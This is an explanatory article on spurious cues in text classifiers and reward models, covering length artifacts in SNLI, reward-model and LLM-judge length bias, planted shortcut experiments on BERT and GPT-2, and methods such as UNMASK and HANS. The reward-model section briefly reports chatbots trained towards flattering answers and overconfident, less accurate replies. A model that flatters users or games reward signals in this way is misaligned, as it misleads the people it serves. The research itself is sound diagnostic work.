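The researchers hadn't expected averages to contain information about length. To check whether words typical of long sentences explained the result, they replaced every word with a random one and repeated the test. Accuracy fell only slightly. When they plotted the norm against sentence length, it fell steeply at first and then more slowly, as the formula predicts.

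*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for sentences of 5 to 28 words, divided by length into six groups. A network using averaged fastText vectors picked the right group 66.6 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for always guessing the most common group. Summing the vectors gave similar results. *Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also reports 66 per cent accuracy with summed vectors, whose norm grew with sentence length. Adding the vectors of longer word sequences lowered accuracy to about 57 per cent.

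These experiments show that information about length is available, but a classifier trained for another purpose may not use it. The probing networks had hidden layers and could approximate a norm, which a linear classifier can't. Conneau and colleagues also compared more than 40 kinds of sentence vector and found that those that revealed length best tended to do worse on most practical tasks. Training favors using length only if length helps predict the labels.

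### Labels with typical lengths

Texts with certain labels have typical lengths because of their purpose. A greeting takes a word or two, while a complaint is longer because it usually explains what happened. In other cases, the people who write the examples create the difference in length.

SNLI is the best-documented case. Its writers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports how many tokens these hypotheses contained. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60 per cent of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer were entailments. If length were unrelated to label, each share would be about a third.

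The researchers suspect that many writers created entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption. In 8.8 per cent of the entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the caption, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. For neutral hypotheses, writers often added a purpose or cause that the caption didn't mention. This may be why Gardner and colleagues found "to" and "for" to be the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis.

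The instructions may have encouraged writers to keep entailed sentences short and make neutral ones longer. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave "There are animals outdoors" (four words) as the entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (eight words) as the neutral sentence. Gururangan and colleagues argue that the example influenced the writers' choice of words, and it could also have influenced the length of their sentences.

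A classifier labelled 67 per cent of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone, but it could use every word in them, so this figure doesn't show how much length contributed. Length was a weaker cue in MNLI, possibly because the texts came from more varied genres.

Other inference datasets don't all follow the SNLI pattern:

| Dataset | Relation between hypothesis length and label |
|---|---|
| CMNLI (Chinese) | neutral is the most common label among the longest hypotheses |
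| MedNLI (clinical notes) | almost none: mean lengths are 5.6 for entailment, 5.2 for neutral and 5.6 for contradiction |
| converted film questions | little or none |
| SEA-NLI (Southeast Asian cultures) | entailments tend to be long and neutral hypotheses short |

The first three rows come from *Quality over Quantity* (2025), *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) and *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018). The third paper took its hypotheses from existing questions and answers, so nobody had to invent a sentence to fit a label.

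The last row comes from *SEA-NLI* (2026), which also tested a rule that used only length. The rule labelled the longest hypotheses as entailments, the middle ones as contradictions and the shortest as neutral. It was right 51.0 per cent of the time on the unfiltered data, 39.0 per cent on the normal test set and 54.0 per cent on the hard one. The researchers conclude that length alone is not enough to predict the label, but 54 per cent is high for a rule that ignores the words. They attribute that score to the large share of entailments in the hard set. If they are right, a rule that always answered "entailment" might also do well.

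A model that learned from SNLI that long hypotheses are neutral would mislabel many long hypotheses in SEA-NLI. This reversal is good evidence that length is a spurious cue in this task, since "entailment" means the same thing in both datasets.

### A terse complaint

Suppose the developer of the shop's chatbot adds two intents, "greeting" and "complaint", with 20 examples each. The greetings are short ("Hello there") and the complaints are long. "Broken" occurs in 5 complaints and no greetings, and "hello" occurs in 14 greetings and 4 complaints. The words "the", "my", "it", "was" and "and" each occur in 12 complaints and 1 greeting, because the complaints have more words.

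A customer types "Kettle broken". The naive Bayes classifier from the second section treats absent words as evidence, so it multiplies these ratios:

| Evidence in "Kettle broken" | Ratio after smoothing |
|---|---|
| contains "broken" | 6 for "complaint" |
| no "hello" | 17/7 for "complaint" |
| no "the", "my", "it", "was" or "and" | 20/9 for "greeting", five times |

The classifier ignores "kettle" because no training example contains it. The first two rows together favour "complaint" by about 15 to 1, but the last row favours "greeting" by about 54 to 1. The classifier therefore gives "greeting" a probability of 0.79, and the chatbot greets a customer who is reporting a broken kettle. If the customer had written "The lid of my kettle was broken and it leaks", the classifier would have given "complaint" a probability above 0.9999.

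The classifier can reasonably treat a two-word message as somewhat more likely to be a greeting, but it mistakenly counts the same evidence five times. It assumes that the absences of the five words are independent, but a two-word message will nearly always lack all five. If it counted their absence only once, the probability of "complaint" would be 0.87.

### Reward models and language models as judges

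Length also affects the numerical scores that reward models give to chatbot answers to questions. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred, then use its scores to train a chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people preferred the longer answer in most pairs, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores.

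*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions. Each question had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the padded correct answer to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the concise correct answer.

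All five models had a length bias, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

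Developers also ask general-purpose language models to compare or grade answers, and the recent measurements of these judges seem to disagree:

- *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judges preferred expanded answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04).
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested, but warns against generalising because it used one set of grading instructions and one measure of length.
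- *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts verbosity as a bias in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, although the tendency to favour an answer for its position has almost disappeared from them.

The scores may not be on the same scale, and a preference can be real but very small. A developer who relies on a judge would have to test that judge with the instructions it will receive.

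### When a longer answer is better

A preference for longer answers can be correct, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. *Judging the Judges* separates the two cases with two kinds of answer pairs. In some, the longer answer added only filler. In others, the shorter answer had been cut off, so the longer one was more complete. On the second kind, all the judges, including the two that didn't reward filler, preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

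Length can also correlate with a quality that developers want. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online. Other users had judged these people to be in the wrong. Answers that took the writer's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after the researchers controlled for the model and the question. Telling people that they are wrong seems to take more words, so a reward model that favoured brevity might also favour flattery.

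The sensible test is the one Fein and colleagues used, which changes only the length and keeps correctness the same. It works well for maths, but they acknowledge that it is much harder to say whether an extra paragraph is padding in advice or an essay.

### Corrections and their side effects

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias from inside the reward model. They averaged the model's internal vectors for padded correct answers and for concise ones, and took the direction p from one average to the other, scaled to a norm of 1. They then removed that direction from the vector h of every new answer:

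h′ = h − (p·h) p

The correction brought the preferences for padded and concise answers closer together in the maths test. The reward models' average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 in the DeBERTa model, but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 in one newer model, as one would expect if the correction removes a penalty on length.

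A simpler correction is to subtract a penalty for every token. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the reward

R′ = R − λ · n / 100

where R is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens, and λ was 0, 4 or 8. With the largest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither changed when they trained the model without a penalty, so the penalty caused both. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

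The proposed explanation is that training shifted from one cue to another. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" add tokens, and reward models already tend to score them lower, so a length penalty further trains the chatbot to drop them. This fits the rise in confidence but explains the loss of accuracy less well, since shorter answers may leave out steps the model needed to get the fact right. The result comes from a single model with 3 billion parameters.

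If suppressing one cue strengthens others, it makes sense to correct several together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length along with features such as the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. Across all the questions in one benchmark, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to choose between answers to the same question, and there, after the correction, the four newer models gave higher rewards to shorter answers. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than it had been before the correction. The overall correlation can still be small because differences between questions can offset a preference for short answers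 within each question.

They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better answers but didn't check thoroughly whether the chatbot had started relying on other surface features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure answer quality.

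## How can reliance on a cue be shown and reduced?

Developers need to measure how much a model relies on a cue, such as length, to tell whether a correction for it has worked. They can count how often the cue occurs with each label, examine the model's errors on texts where the cue suggests the wrong label, edit the cue out of a text and see whether the prediction changes, or intervene in the model's internal calculations. Each test gives stronger evidence than the one before it that the model uses the cue, but also takes more work.

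Ravuru and Srivastava used a program called UNMASK to find that BERT relied on nine of ten surface features of MNLI and RoBERTa on six. UNMASK automates everything except the internal intervention, and then attempts a repair.

### Counting patterns in the data

UNMASK first uses GPT-4o to read MNLI sentence pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and propose surface patterns that recur in them. GPT-4o also writes each pattern as a one-line Python test that returns true or false for any pair. One test, for example, returns true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the tests, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. This produced 625 candidate patterns from 5,000 pairs, and 172 remained after the program removed duplicates and tests that didn't work.

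The program then sets aside 30 per cent of the pairs. It applies Fisher's exact test to the rest to find the probability of such an uneven distribution if pattern and label were unrelated. A correction for multiple testing limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. A pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on the pairs set aside. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage (the share of the label's examples that have the pattern) and precision (the share of the pattern's examples that have the label).

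Replication guards against chance findings, but both sets of pairs come from the same dataset, so a habit shared by all its writers would appear in both.

The odds ratio alone is a poor guide to how much a pattern matters. "More than two words in common" has an odds ratio of only 3.49 for entailment, but it occurs in 88.5 per cent of entailed pairs and in about three-quarters of all pairs (calculated from its precision). "Always" paired with "never" has the highest odds ratio but occurs in only 1 per cent of contradictions.

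Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the counting stages, but no others, on RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers that reward models have to rank. In its Focus subset, a reward model should reject 82 per cent of answers of more than 300 words. The odds ratio of 6.39 implies about 42 per cent for shorter answers. In the Ties subset, which they describe as neutral in length by design, the figures are 84 per cent for answers much longer than the prompt and about 72 per cent for the rest. Long answers are therefore more often wrong in these subsets, whereas older reward models learned to prefer them. The researchers tested no reward model at this stage, but the figures suggest that one biased towards short answers could get a better score than it deserves.

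Counting also can't separate spurious words from genuine ones. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), a logistic regression trained on film reviews gave the name "Seagal" a larger weight than the word "failure". *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) proposes comparing several domains, because a genuine word should be useful in all of them while a director's name should not. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this works only if at least one dataset lacks the spurious pattern, which is unlikely when the people who wrote the datasets followed the same instructions.

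### Errors where the cue and the label disagree

A model that relies on a cue should make mistakes when the cue points to the wrong label. Ordinary test sets contain few such cases, so someone usually has to write them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for NLI with a test set called HANS. They suspected that models use three rules:

| Rule: the hypothesis follows if ... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | MNLI pairs for and against the rule |
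|---|---|---|---|
| all its words occur in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| it is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

The researchers used templates to generate 30,000 pairs. The rule gives the right label for half of them and the wrong label for the rest. BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, were almost always right on the first half, but in most cases they got less than 10 per cent of the second half right. BERT got every pair wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

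The models' errors were nearly all on examples where the correct label was not entailment, as one would expect if they followed the rules. The sentences are unusual, but their difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this pattern, because crowd workers got 75 per cent right where the correct label was entailment and 77 per cent where it was not. A model that always answered "entailment" would score exactly 50 per cent overall, so the total score on HANS can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that follows the rules completely.

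UNMASK does a similar check with existing examples. For a pattern b and its label k, it compares

P(predicts k | b present, true label is not k)

with the rate at which the model predicts k when b is absent. In the invented shop, this would show how often the classifier labels cancellations with a question mark as "order status". All ten MNLI patterns passed this check on both models, yet the editing test later confirmed only six of them for RoBERTa. The check is easier to pass because examples with a pattern can have other things in common. Cancellations in question form tend to be longer and often contain "you", so the classifier might respond to these features and not to the question mark.

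Planting a cue avoids this problem, because the experimenter knows which examples contain it and why. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added the word "honestly" to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the training reviews with one, two, three, four and five stars respectively. A second test set reversed these percentages. They also planted six other cues, including place names, a formal or casual style, and imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway.

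BERT's accuracy on reviews was 63.4 per cent when "honestly" followed the training pattern and 36.4 per cent when the pattern was reversed. On short texts with four emotion labels, its accuracy fell from 91.4 to 20.3 per cent when the cue was "honestly" and from 89.1 to 30.2 per cent when the cue was style. Larger models weren't always more robust. On the reviews with "honestly", the F1 score fell from 0.72 to 0.16 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 0.51 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

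The reversed test is very severe. No five-star review in the training data lacked "honestly", so even a statistically ideal classifier would misclassify every five-star review without it. The models are also old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Most earlier experiments had planted a single word or symbol. The benchmark was useful because it showed that classifiers can also learn a cue spread across the whole text, such as its style.

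### Minimal edits

A minimal edit removes a cue and leaves the correct label as it was. In UNMASK, GPT-4o writes the edit, the Python test confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing which label it should have. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted edit, the program calculates

Δp = p(k | edited pair) − p(k | original pair)

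where p(k | ...) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label k. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test is significant at the 1 per cent level.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change for BERT (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
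| more than half the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| over 40% of the combined vocabulary shared | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
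| "all" or similar in one sentence, "no" or similar in the other | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "and", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

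Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to show that a strong correlation needn't lead to reliance, but UNMASK's evidence that BERT ignores this pattern is weak. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that count as exploited. The result wasn't significant because only 27 edited pairs were available, and by the researchers' own calculation, a test of that size would detect such an effect only 34 per cent of the time. The pattern is also almost a special case of the one with an odds ratio of 8.05, which BERT does exploit. It would be odd if BERT used the general pattern but ignored its clearest instances.

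The other figures could be too high. When a pair contains more than one of the patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so each figure is an upper limit on the contribution of its pattern. The three overlap patterns often occur in the same pairs, so their effects can't be added up. Reducing the overlap also means replacing words, which can make a valid inference harder to recognise, so some of the 11 to 15 points may reflect BERT's limited vocabulary rather than a rule about shared words.

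An edit can also change the correct label by accident. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 NLI edits had kept the label. At that rate, a model that responded correctly to every label change could lose up to 10 points without using any cue. Accidental label changes are unlikely to explain the three patterns that only BERT exploits, because RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points on the same edits.

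Other edits may have removed too little. In one published example, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda because no one knows how to build them that way. In the edited version, they "cannot" take this form because the method is "unknown". This passes the Python test, whose list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot". A model that relies on negation in general can still use the negation in the edited sentence, so the measured effect will be too small.

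The length pattern adds evidence about classifiers, whereas most other evidence about length concerns datasets or reward models. About 60 per cent of the pairs with a much longer hypothesis are neutral, which fits the tendency of SNLI's writers to add details to neutral sentences. BERT and RoBERTa became less likely to predict "neutral" when GPT-4o removed the difference in length. But GPT-4o had to cut words from the hypothesis or add words to the premise, which may also have changed the content. The edits therefore show that both models respond to length or to something that accompanies it, though length is the most obvious candidate.

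### Why no sentiment word counted as exploited

None of the 13 sentiment patterns that UNMASK tested on film reviews counted as exploited. Ravuru and Srivastava's main explanation is that the words in these patterns are what the task measures, but in the appendix they say the model has learned to ignore the correlations. These explanations conflict, since a good classifier should use the words that the task measures.

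Another experiment in the same paper makes it very unlikely that BERT ignores them. The researchers used a method called LEACE to erase the directions in BERT's internal vectors that correspond to eight of the patterns. Accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 92.1 to 72.2 per cent. The researchers point out that LEACE erases much more than a few words, because the vectors for different expressions of praise share these directions. That supports the simpler explanation that BERT uses the praise left in an edited review.

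A minimal edit therefore tests whether the model needs a particular feature when the rest of the evidence stays in place. The edit can't show whether the feature is spurious, so someone has to judge that before the test, as Eisenstein argued about correlations. If the shop's classifier keeps its prediction when a developer changes "cancel" to "call off", that is a sign of robustness, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores the word "cancel".

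### Interventions inside the model

Editing the input doesn't show which parts of a model process a cue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) looked for those parts in GPT-2. The researchers planted actors' names in film reviews, then trained the model to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names occurred in 72 of about 25,000 training reviews.

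The model was 77 per cent accurate on reviews with their original names. When the researchers inserted the name of the actor associated with the opposite label, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, nearly every review with a misleading name got the wrong label. Accuracy fell by 4 points even when only 80 per cent of an actor's reviews had the associated label and the names occurred in just 0.1 per cent of the data.

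To locate the cause, they ran the model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a neutral name of the same length. They repeated the first run, but replaced the output of one component with its output from the second run. If this changed the prediction, that component carried information about the name. Three attention heads in the last layers had the largest effect. Attention heads copy information from some tokens to others, and these three attended more to the planted names than to neutral ones.

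Before the heads could use a name, the first feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately, had to add information to the name's vector. The heads then moved that information to the position where the model chooses a label. Inserting only this pathway's activity into a run with a neutral name reproduced 57 per cent of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69 per cent on negative ones. The rest must come through other components.

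Eshuijs and colleagues then disabled the heads. The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 to 6 points, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on negative reviews, but by only 0.8 points on positive ones.

They also turned the method into a score for each token i:

score(i) = Σ_h A_hi · LD(x_i W_h)

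The sum runs over the heads h that have a strong effect on the label. A_hi is the attention weight that head h gives to token i, x_i is the token's vector, W_h is the matrix that the head applies to it, and LD is the resulting difference between the scores of the two labels. Planted names stood out more clearly by this score than by two established methods. The score needs only one pass through the model, whereas LIME, one of the two methods, needed 3,000 altered copies of each review.

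An actor's name is a convenient cue to study because it can be replaced with a neutral name. It is less clear whether the method would work for a final question mark. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their score could make a full stop look important only because the model stores its conclusion there. Style and length would be harder to study because neither has a single token to trace. The study also covers only one small model from 2019, and disabling heads may work less well in larger models, where later components can take over from disabled ones.

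### Changing the training data

The simplest repair is to weaken the correlation in the training data. In the shop's 40 utterances, 18 status requests and 2 cancellations end in a question mark. If the developer rewrites 8 of the cancellations as questions and 8 of the status requests as statements, each intent has 10 utterances with a question mark and 10 without. For the naive Bayes classifier, this has the same effect as stripping the punctuation, but a model that can interpret the question mark in context can still use it.

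The new examples can introduce cues of their own. If all 8 rewritten cancellations begin with "Can you", those words become a sign of cancellation. The developer should use the same openings for both intents, such as "Can you cancel my order?" and "Can you tell me where my parcel is?"

McCoy and colleagues found this problem on a larger scale. They added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to MNLI, enlarging it by about 8 per cent, and BERT then did very well on new HANS pairs. Its accuracy on MNLI barely changed, from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent, but that of a model without access to word order fell from 72.4 to 66.0 per cent. This model couldn't distinguish many of the new pairs from ordinary ones with the opposite label.

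They also withheld some types of sentence to see whether BERT had learned something general. It did well on the withheld sentences that began with an adverb, but it misclassified every passive sentence where the hypothesis does follow. The added data contained many passives where the hypothesis doesn't follow, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "no entailment".

Edited examples carry the same risk. Ravuru and Srivastava deliberately kept their hundreds of edited pairs for testing rather than training. They cite earlier research finding that the benefit of such examples depends on the kind of edit, and note that the edits can leave their own artifacts. Training on the pairs would also have spoiled the test, because a model can learn to recognise how GPT-4o rewrites sentences while still relying on the original cue.

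### Changing the training procedure

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and give more influence to the examples that contradict the cue. The simplest way is to weight them more heavily. The shop's original data has 18 questions about status and 2 about cancellations, so giving each cancellation question nine times the weight makes the two groups count equally.

A product of experts achieves something similar with a second, very simple model that sees only the cue. During training, the system multiplies the probabilities of the two models and rescales them:

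p(k | x) ∝ p_main(k | x) · p_cue(k | cue)

In the shop, the cue model gives a message with a question mark a probability of 0.9 for "order status". If the main model starts at 0.5, the product is also 0.9. The remaining error is 0.1 for each of the 18 status questions and 0.9 for each of the 2 cancellations, so the errors total 1.8 in each group and offset each other. Training therefore doesn't lead the main model to give the question mark any weight. After training, the developer discards the cue model.

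The method that needs the least computation retrains only the last layer. The developer keeps the encoder, the part of the model that turns a text into a vector, and fits a new linear classifier to a balanced selection of examples. For each cue, every combination of label and cue (present or absent) has the same number of examples. The shop's data would provide only 2 utterances per combination, or 8 in all, far too few to fit a classifier on BERT's vectors.

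Ravuru and Srivastava tried these methods with the patterns that UNMASK found. The first column of figures shows accuracy on HANS, and the second shows worst-group accuracy on the CivilComments toxicity data. All are percentages for BERT, averaged over three training runs.

| Repair | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| product of experts | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| product of experts and weighted examples | 65.0 | 64.7 |
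| whole model retrained on balanced groups | 56.8 | 67.0 |
| last layer retrained on balanced groups | no gain | 71.8 |

The ranking of the methods nearly reverses between the two tasks. Retraining the last layer is best on CivilComments, where it matches an earlier result that needed human labels for the groups. On NLI it doesn't help, and it lowers BERT's score on MNLI by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava offer an explanation that they didn't test. They suggest that a new last layer is enough when the encoder already separates the classes and the cue is a mention of a group that mostly goes with one label. The NLI patterns are spread over three labels and involve comparisons between two sentences, which a linear classifier on fixed vectors may not be able to reweight.

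The best gain on HANS, 12.6 points, is large, but much of the problem remains. On pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, BERT improved from 9.5 to 55.5 per cent. Where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, it improved only from 1.4 to 19.3 per cent. RoBERTa scored 74.5 per cent on HANS without any repair and 78.6 with the best one, so switching to a better pretrained model helped more than repairing BERT. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa did worse than BERT before repair.

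Much of the gain also seems to come from the product of experts rather than from UNMASK's search for patterns. The product of experts reached 60.5 per cent on HANS with single words chosen by a simple correlation measure, compared with 63.8 per cent with UNMASK's patterns. The single-word figure comes from one training run.

Measures of success can also disagree. In the minimal-edit test, retraining the last layer cut BERT's reliance on the NLI patterns by 62 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the product of experts. Yet only the product of experts improved accuracy on HANS. The retrained layer may have become less confident about everything, which would make the changes after every edit smaller without making more answers correct. Its accuracy on MNLI also fell, which fits this explanation.

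*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* had already found that no repair worked for every cue. Zhou and colleagues tested a method that retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on examples the model had got wrong or was unsure of. It noticeably reduced the damage from reversed cues in only 6 of 12 cases. Another method selects the relevant sentences before classifying. Its F1 score barely changed (0.505 to 0.501) when the planted cue was a sentence about where the reviewer was writing, but fell from 0.511 to 0.191 when the cue was formal or casual language. Style runs through every sentence, so the method could not remove it by leaving sentences out.

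Most of these methods require knowing the cue in advance, but invariant risk minimisation instead requires data from several sources. Grunenwald and colleagues found that it rejected three kinds of shortcut: features that the label itself produces, features that share a cause with the label, and features that depend on how the examples were selected.

### Testing an intent classifier

A developer can apply most of this to a chatbot without special software. The first step is to count how often each cue occurs with each intent. With 20 examples per intent, even a strong cue can fail to reach statistical significance, so the counts can help the developer choose which cues to test but can't rule any out.

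Next, someone who didn't write the training examples should write test messages for every combination of cue and intent, including cancellations phrased as questions, status requests without a question mark, and complaints of two or three words. The developer should report accuracy for each combination separately, because an average wouldn't show whether the classifier is right only when the cue points to the correct intent.

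The last step is to edit messages in two ways, one that removes the cue but keeps the intent and one that keeps the cue but changes the intent. If only the first kind of edit were tested, a classifier that gave every message the same label would pass.

| Cue | Removes the cue, same intent | Keeps the cue, different intent |
|---|---|---|
| final question mark | "Can you cancel my order?" → "Can you cancel my order" | "Can you cancel my order?" → "Can you track my order?" |
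| sentence template | "Where is my parcel?" → "Do you know where my parcel is?" | "Where is my parcel?" → "Where is my refund?" |
| preposition | "When will it get to me?" → "When will it reach me?" | "I want to track my order" → "I want to cancel my order" |
| length | "Kettle broken" → "The kettle I bought from you is broken" | "Track order" → "Cancel order" |

A second person should label the edited messages without seeing the originals, since some edits change more than the developer intended. Edits to prepositions need particular care. "When will the parcel from you arrive?" is about a delivery, but changing "from" to "to" makes it a question about a return, so the classifier's prediction should change.

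A single edit rarely changes only the cue. The new version of "Where is my parcel?" is also three words longer, and the longer message about the kettle adds several function words. The developer can check the effect of these extra changes with a control edit. For example, "Where is my parcel, the blue one?" adds three words but keeps the template. For the question mark, the control is to replace it with a full stop, as in the Japanese experiment.

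The number of pairs matters as much as their quality. If none of 30 edits changes the predicted intent, the true rate of changes could still be nearly 10 per cent. A t-test at the 5 per cent level would need about 80 pairs for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as weak as the one UNMASK missed with 27. Recording the probabilities as well as the labels is useful, because an edit that lowers the probability of "cancel order" from 0.95 to 0.55 may not change the label but leaves the message close to the decision boundary.

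If the classifier fails, rewriting the training examples is usually the best first repair for a small dataset, because weighting examples or retraining the last layer would depend on a handful of utterances. The developer then needs new test messages, because the old ones guided the repair, and should retest every cue, not only the one that caused the failure. A developer who uses a hosted language model can't count cues in its training data or disable its attention heads, but can still test it with the conflicting messages and the paired edits, and should do so again whenever the provider changes the model.
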